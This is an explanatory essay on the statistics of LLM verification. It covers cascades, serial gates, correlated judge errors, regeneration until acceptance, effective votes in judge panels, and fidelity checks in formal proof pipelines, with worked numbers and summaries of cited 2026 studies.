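The drop from 85% to 65% represents automation bias. But even a perfect expert leaves 40 errors, because those claims never reach the expert. Confident early acceptances set a floor on the number of errors. If s is the share of wrong claims that the judge accepts, and m is the share of the escalated ones that the expert misses, the share that gets through is

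s + (1 − s)m,

which can't be less than s. To lower the floor, the judge has to accept fewer wrong claims. If a stricter threshold sent half of the 40 to the expert who catches 85%, the total would fall from 64 to 47, but the expert would also have more right claims to read.

Claims that the expert approves can be less reliable than those the judge approves. In the first row, 24 of the expert's 224 acceptances are wrong (11%), compared with 40 of the judge's 640 (6%). The expert is the better verifier but received a much worse set of claims, 44% of which were wrong.

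### Gates in series

In a cascade, one verifier's acceptance is enough to let a claim through. With gates in series, every verifier has to accept the claim, so a later gate can still reject one that an earlier gate wrongly accepted. Whether this removes the floor on false acceptances depends on whether the gates make the same mistakes.

The arithmetic is simplest with odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. If p is the share of answers that are right, the odds are p/(1 − p). A gate with false rejection rate r and false acceptance rate a lets through a share 1 − r of the right answers and a share a of the wrong ones, so passing it multiplies the odds by

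(1 − r)/a.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses this rule as the central tool in a theory of systems built from many model calls. If the gates' errors are independent, every gate multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by the same factor. Suppose half the answers are right, and each gate accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. The odds are 1/0.3, or 3.3 to 1, after one gate and 412 to 1 after five, so 99.8% of the answers accepted by all five gates are right.

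### Errors that get past every gate

Independence fails if some errors are much harder to catch than others. For example, suppose 80 of 100 wrong answers have an obvious flaw that each gate misses 15% of the time, and the other 20 have a subtle flaw that each gate misses 90% of the time. The average miss rate across all 100 is 30%, so the first gate lets 30 through, but 18 of those have the subtle flaw. The second gate therefore passes 60% of the wrong answers that reach it, and the third passes 83%. About 12 wrong answers get past five gates, compared with fewer than one if the gates' errors were independent.

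Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, makes this into a general model. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of getting past a gate. If right answers always pass, the share of accepted answers that are right after k gates is

p / [p + (1 − p)mₖ],

where mₖ is the average of αᵏ over all the wrong answers. Under independence α is the same for every wrong answer, so mₖ is just αᵏ. Han's main example keeps the average α at 30% but spreads the values out until two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

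| Gates | Accepted answers that are right, if gates are independent | The same, in Han's model | How far independence underestimates the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | not at all |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 20 times |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | about 3,000 times |

To make 99% of accepted answers right, four gates would be enough under independence, but Han's model needs 15.

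The model gets worse if a share u of the wrong answers gets past every gate, however many there are. Then mₖ never falls below u, and the share of accepted answers that are right can't exceed

p / [p + (1 − p)u].

With half the answers right and u at 10%, this ceiling is 91%. If only 4% of the answers are right, as in the first section's invented set of attempts at open problems, the ceiling is 29%. Gates in series therefore also have a floor on errors, which consists of the errors that no gate catches.

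### How more gates can do harm

Real verifiers also reject some right answers, such as a correct proof in unusual notation. In another of Han's examples, each gate accepts right answers 67% of the time on average, but some right answers pass more easily than others. The wrong answers are the same as before. The last column follows from Han's assumptions.

| Gates | Accepted answers that are right, if gates are independent | The same, in Han's model | Right answers that pass every gate, in Han's model |
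|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 67% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% | 33% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% | 6% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 62.3% | 1% |

Beyond five gates, the accepted answers become less reliable. By then, most of the surviving wrong answers nearly always pass a gate, while few right answers pass that easily, so each new gate removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Another gate helps only if the surviving right answers are more likely to pass it than the surviving wrong ones. A user might want to stop well before five gates, because five discard 82% of the right answers.

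### What is proved and what is assumed

Han's proofs assume that each answer has a fixed chance of passing and that the gates' verdicts on it are otherwise independent. Under these assumptions, the formulas for k gates and for the ceiling are exact. Han also proves that if right answers always pass, each gate adds less evidence than the one before, however α varies. In that case, extrapolating from the first gate is always too optimistic.

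The assumption suits repeated runs of one judge but suits judges from different model families less well, because one family may easily catch an error that another misses. The figures, such as 95.3%, depend on a correlation and a distribution that Han chose for illustration, and Han tested the method only on synthetic data.

There is evidence that some errors are much harder to catch than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. The judges accepted about half of these answers on average. If their errors had been independent, roughly 15% of the wrong answers would have got past six or more judges, but a third did.

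Anyone with a set of wrong answers can measure this correlation by running the judge twice on each. If the judge accepts a share m₁ of them on a single run and a share m₂ on both runs, the correlation is

(m₂ − m₁²) / [m₁(1 − m₁)].

For example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers on one run and 15.3% on both runs has a correlation of 0.3 between runs. The wrong answers should come from the model whose work the judge will check, since a judge may catch other errors but miss that model's. The ceiling is much harder to measure. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer could barely distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, and telling them apart took about 50.

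### Regenerating an answer until it passes

Many systems keep generating answers until one passes verification. This works very well with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. Lean can reject a thousand attempts at a proof, and the one it finally accepts is still valid. With an imperfect verifier, each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to get through.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give the exact result for independent attempts. The share of final answers that are right follows the first section's formula for acceptances. If each attempt is right with probability p, the average number of attempts is

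1 / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a].

If a generator is right 20% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, each attempt has an 18% chance of producing an accepted right answer and a 12% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. Getting an accepted answer takes 3.3 attempts on average, and 40% of accepted answers are wrong.

Stopping after a fixed number of attempts doesn't change this ceiling. By Iyengar's formula, the chance of getting a right answer from the process rises from 18% with one attempt to 58% with ten, but can never exceed 60%. The generator produces at least one right answer in ten attempts 89% of the time, but the judge can't reliably pick it out.

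Problems usually differ in difficulty, which makes regeneration worse. Suppose the generator gets 38% of easy problems right and 2% of hard ones, and half the problems are of each kind. The average is still 20%, and with a single attempt per problem, 40% of the accepted answers are still wrong, but many hard problems have no accepted answer. If the system keeps trying until every problem has one, 21% of the answers to easy problems and 89% of those to hard problems are wrong, or 55% overall. Regeneration replaces "no answer" with a wrong answer on most of the hard problems. Limiting attempts is therefore useful for accuracy as well as cost.

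Even when a system can try again, a higher false rejection rate r raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so Han's suggestion that false rejections only add attempts isn't quite right. In the first example, if the judge never rejected a right answer, that share would fall from 40% to 37.5%.

Errors also accumulate when each accepted answer becomes a step in a longer argument. If 2% of accepted steps are wrong, a 40-step argument has a 55% chance of containing at least one wrong step. *NOVA* (2026) models a system that adds accepted results to a store that influences its later work. If the false acceptance rate stays fixed, invalid results can enter the store faster than new, genuine ones.

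### How many independent votes a panel is worth

People build panels from different models hoping the models will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

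Kohli summarizes the overlap in errors with an effective number of votes. If k judges have an average pairwise error correlation of c, this number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)c].

If their errors were uncorrelated, nine judges would count as nine independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, at which nine judges count as only 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would count as only 2.6.

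The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Removing any one of six of the judges raised the panel's accuracy. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

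Some of these shared errors may be reasonable, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. But the effective number was still only 2.7 for sentences on which at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 for RewardBench's response pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
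| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Scarinci and colleagues: seven model families, three prompts each | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which also used RewardBench pairs, is the source of the middle three rows. Its results show that a higher effective number doesn't always mean better verdicts. The three frontier models were worth only 1.4 votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. The small models' mistakes were more varied but also more frequent.

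A panel of judges can sometimes be more accurate than any of its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had 21 judge configurations check product facts against the text of product listings. The majority vote matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single configuration did better. However, when the majority agreed with the label from the program that generated the data, the researchers usually accepted that label without human review. The final labels therefore partly reflect the panel's own votes, which favours the panel in this comparison.

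The average correlation also doesn't show how often all the judges fail together. Suppose three judges each get two of four questions wrong, and every pair of judges shares exactly one mistake. All three pairs could share a mistake on the same question, which no judge then gets right, or each pair could share a mistake on a different question, so that at least one judge is right on each question. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases.

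Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no vote, router or cascade that returns one of its members' answers can be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain, but the gap suggests that shared failures are more common than pairwise correlations imply. The checks in *RouteAudit* also tended to fail together, which limited what any router could gain.

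### Repeated mistakes in a cascade

A stricter threshold lowers a cascade's floor only if the next verifier catches the extra errors it receives. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using JEV, the cheap typed decision model, and three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The test items, which included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, came from seven benchmarks with human labels.

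JEV can make the same mistakes as language models, even though it returns probabilities without writing out any reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch collected JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items rated on ordered scales, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. To allow for general habits such as strict marking, the researchers calculated how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label. Based on those rates, only 50% of the verdicts would have been expected to match JEV's errors.

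Cascades that started with JEV gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the threshold in hindsight. When the second tier used more expensive models from the same companies, they gained at most 1.7 points over the best judge at either price level. In the main experiment, though, a cascade matched the best language model at under half its cost on seven of the nine sets. This fits the earlier results, in which cascades from JEV to GPT-6 mainly saved money.

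The result holds for a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, as well as for JEV. The language models repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%.

Some of the errors may be defensible. Of JEV's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges also worked from shorter criteria than the raters' full instructions, so they may all have missed the same unstated convention. A cascade would still fail to catch errors caused by a shared misreading of the criteria, but clarifying the criteria might fix them more cheaply than adding another judge.

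### Using another model family

Correlated errors can lead judges to make the same mistakes as one another, and can lead a judge to miss the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer. Using a judge from a different model family seems to help more with the second problem than the first.

Using judges from different model families reduces shared errors only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found no real difference between companies among frontier models, but the errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. A difference in ability may therefore matter more than a difference in company, although a weaker judge also adds mistakes of its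 own.

Studies of what judges find in a text are more encouraging. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), repeated reviews by one model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. In the product study by Scarinci and colleagues, panels of three model families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for panels of one family with three prompts.

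*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that model verifiers accept wrong solutions more readily from themselves and from models in their own family. The more the solver and verifier resembled each other, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. This supports choosing a verifier from another family, but how hard the answer is to check also matters. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble catching errors in Gemini's proofs, so self-preference can't fully explain Gemini's trouble with its own errors.

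A fixed marking scheme may reduce favouritism, but the evidence conflicts. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no clear self-preference in two models that followed one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, judges with a marking scheme still ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher in a list of eight than other judges did.

Rewording the prompt does very little. Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.15 to 2.18 votes under every wording tested, and asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. Results on starting a fresh session are mixed. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors, though they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* found no clear sign that a fresh session changes which errors a model notices.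 A fresh session may stop a model from defending its own answer without giving it knowledge it lacks.

### Using other evidence, formal checkers and people

If two judges read the same text and know the same things, a false statement that sounds right can mislead both. A judge that opens the cited article or runs the code gets information that the text does not contain. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that verification works best with outside evidence, tools or formal checks, and that models often fail to correct themselves without them. The Ramanujan Challenge results suggest the same, since false acceptances on code halved when graders also had a pipeline that ran it. But neither source measured error correlation directly, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

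The new evidence must be able to expose the error. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI-assisted work in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both the proposing and the verifying model accepted it, as would a false claim that a numerical simulation happened to confirm on the one set of random numbers tried.

A formal checker removes shared errors almost entirely for the property it checks, because an argument's persuasiveness doesn't affect whether a kernel accepts it. Test suites offer much weaker protection. Iyengar compared the standard tests for a set of programming problems with a more thorough set. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's remaining mistakes tend to be in unusual cases, which the tests are also likely to leave out. Test results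 therefore need to be recalibrated whenever the generating model changes.

The people who write checks can also share assumptions. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the automatic checks of a programming benchmark. The benchmark's builders had first blamed the model for all but one of them. Running a reference solution through the checks could not expose every defect, because the reference and the checks sometimes relied on the same assumption.

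Some direct evidence suggests that people are more independent than models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same tasks. The human estimate comes from drawing labels at random from all the annotators' answers, so it can't detect habits that ten particular people might share.

How often people and a machine make the same errors depends on what the people see. In the DeepMind study, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters less accurate where the AI was wrong, so hiding the verdict should make their errors less correlated with the AI's. The people who checked translations for *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a study of turning ordinary language into formal statements, saw no judge's verdict and no sign of which method had produced each translation.

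### One model on both sides of a formal check

A formal tier is still exposed to correlated errors if one model both writes the formal statement and judges whether it matches the original claim. A model that misreads "A and (B or C)" as "(A and B) or C" when writing the statement may well misread it the same way when checking it. If it does, the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

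Proof search makes this worse, because an altered statement is often easier to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model translates 1,000 hard conjectures, 900 faithfully and 100 into something easier. If a prover then proves 5% of the faithful statements and 80% of the easier ones, it produces 45 proofs of the intended theorems and 80 of other theorems. The share of unfaithful statements therefore rises from 10% of the translations to 64% of the proved statements. A fidelity judge then reviews the 125 proved statements, and the table shows the results if it passes all the faithful ones.

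| Fidelity judge | Unfaithful statements missed (of 80) | Share of final results that prove the wrong theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model that misses 20% | 16 | 26% |
| The translating model, which repeats its misreading and misses 60% | 48 | 52% |

A more reliable kernel would not change any of these figures. Similarly, most of the technically correct answers to the Erdős problems solved the wrong version of a problem. Those answers were in ordinary language, but a proof in Lean would have had the same fault.

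One precaution is to divide the work between models from different families. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro to translate Lean statements back into ordinary language and gpt-oss-120b to compare the results with the textbook. The comparison model came from a different family to avoid shared blind spots, but this choice alone does not show how many errors it prevents.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* uses a solver for part of the comparison. After the round trip, the model translates the rule into logic a second time, and the solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. In tests on Texas statutes, rules that failed this check changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, according to an automatic measure. A rule can still pass if the model misreads it the same way both times.

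A separate judge can also make mistakes. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), people checked 50 cases that Claude Opus 4.5 had judged for faithfulness and found that it had missed a subtle error in six. People make such mistakes too. According to *ReForm* (2025), 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in the miniF2F benchmark and 38.5% of those in ProofNet had errors of meaning. A person who writes the statement before the AI starts work, as Lean's comparator allows, can still get it wrong, but the mistake won't come from the model that searches for the proof. A second person can then compare the statement with the original claim without seeing any model's verdict.
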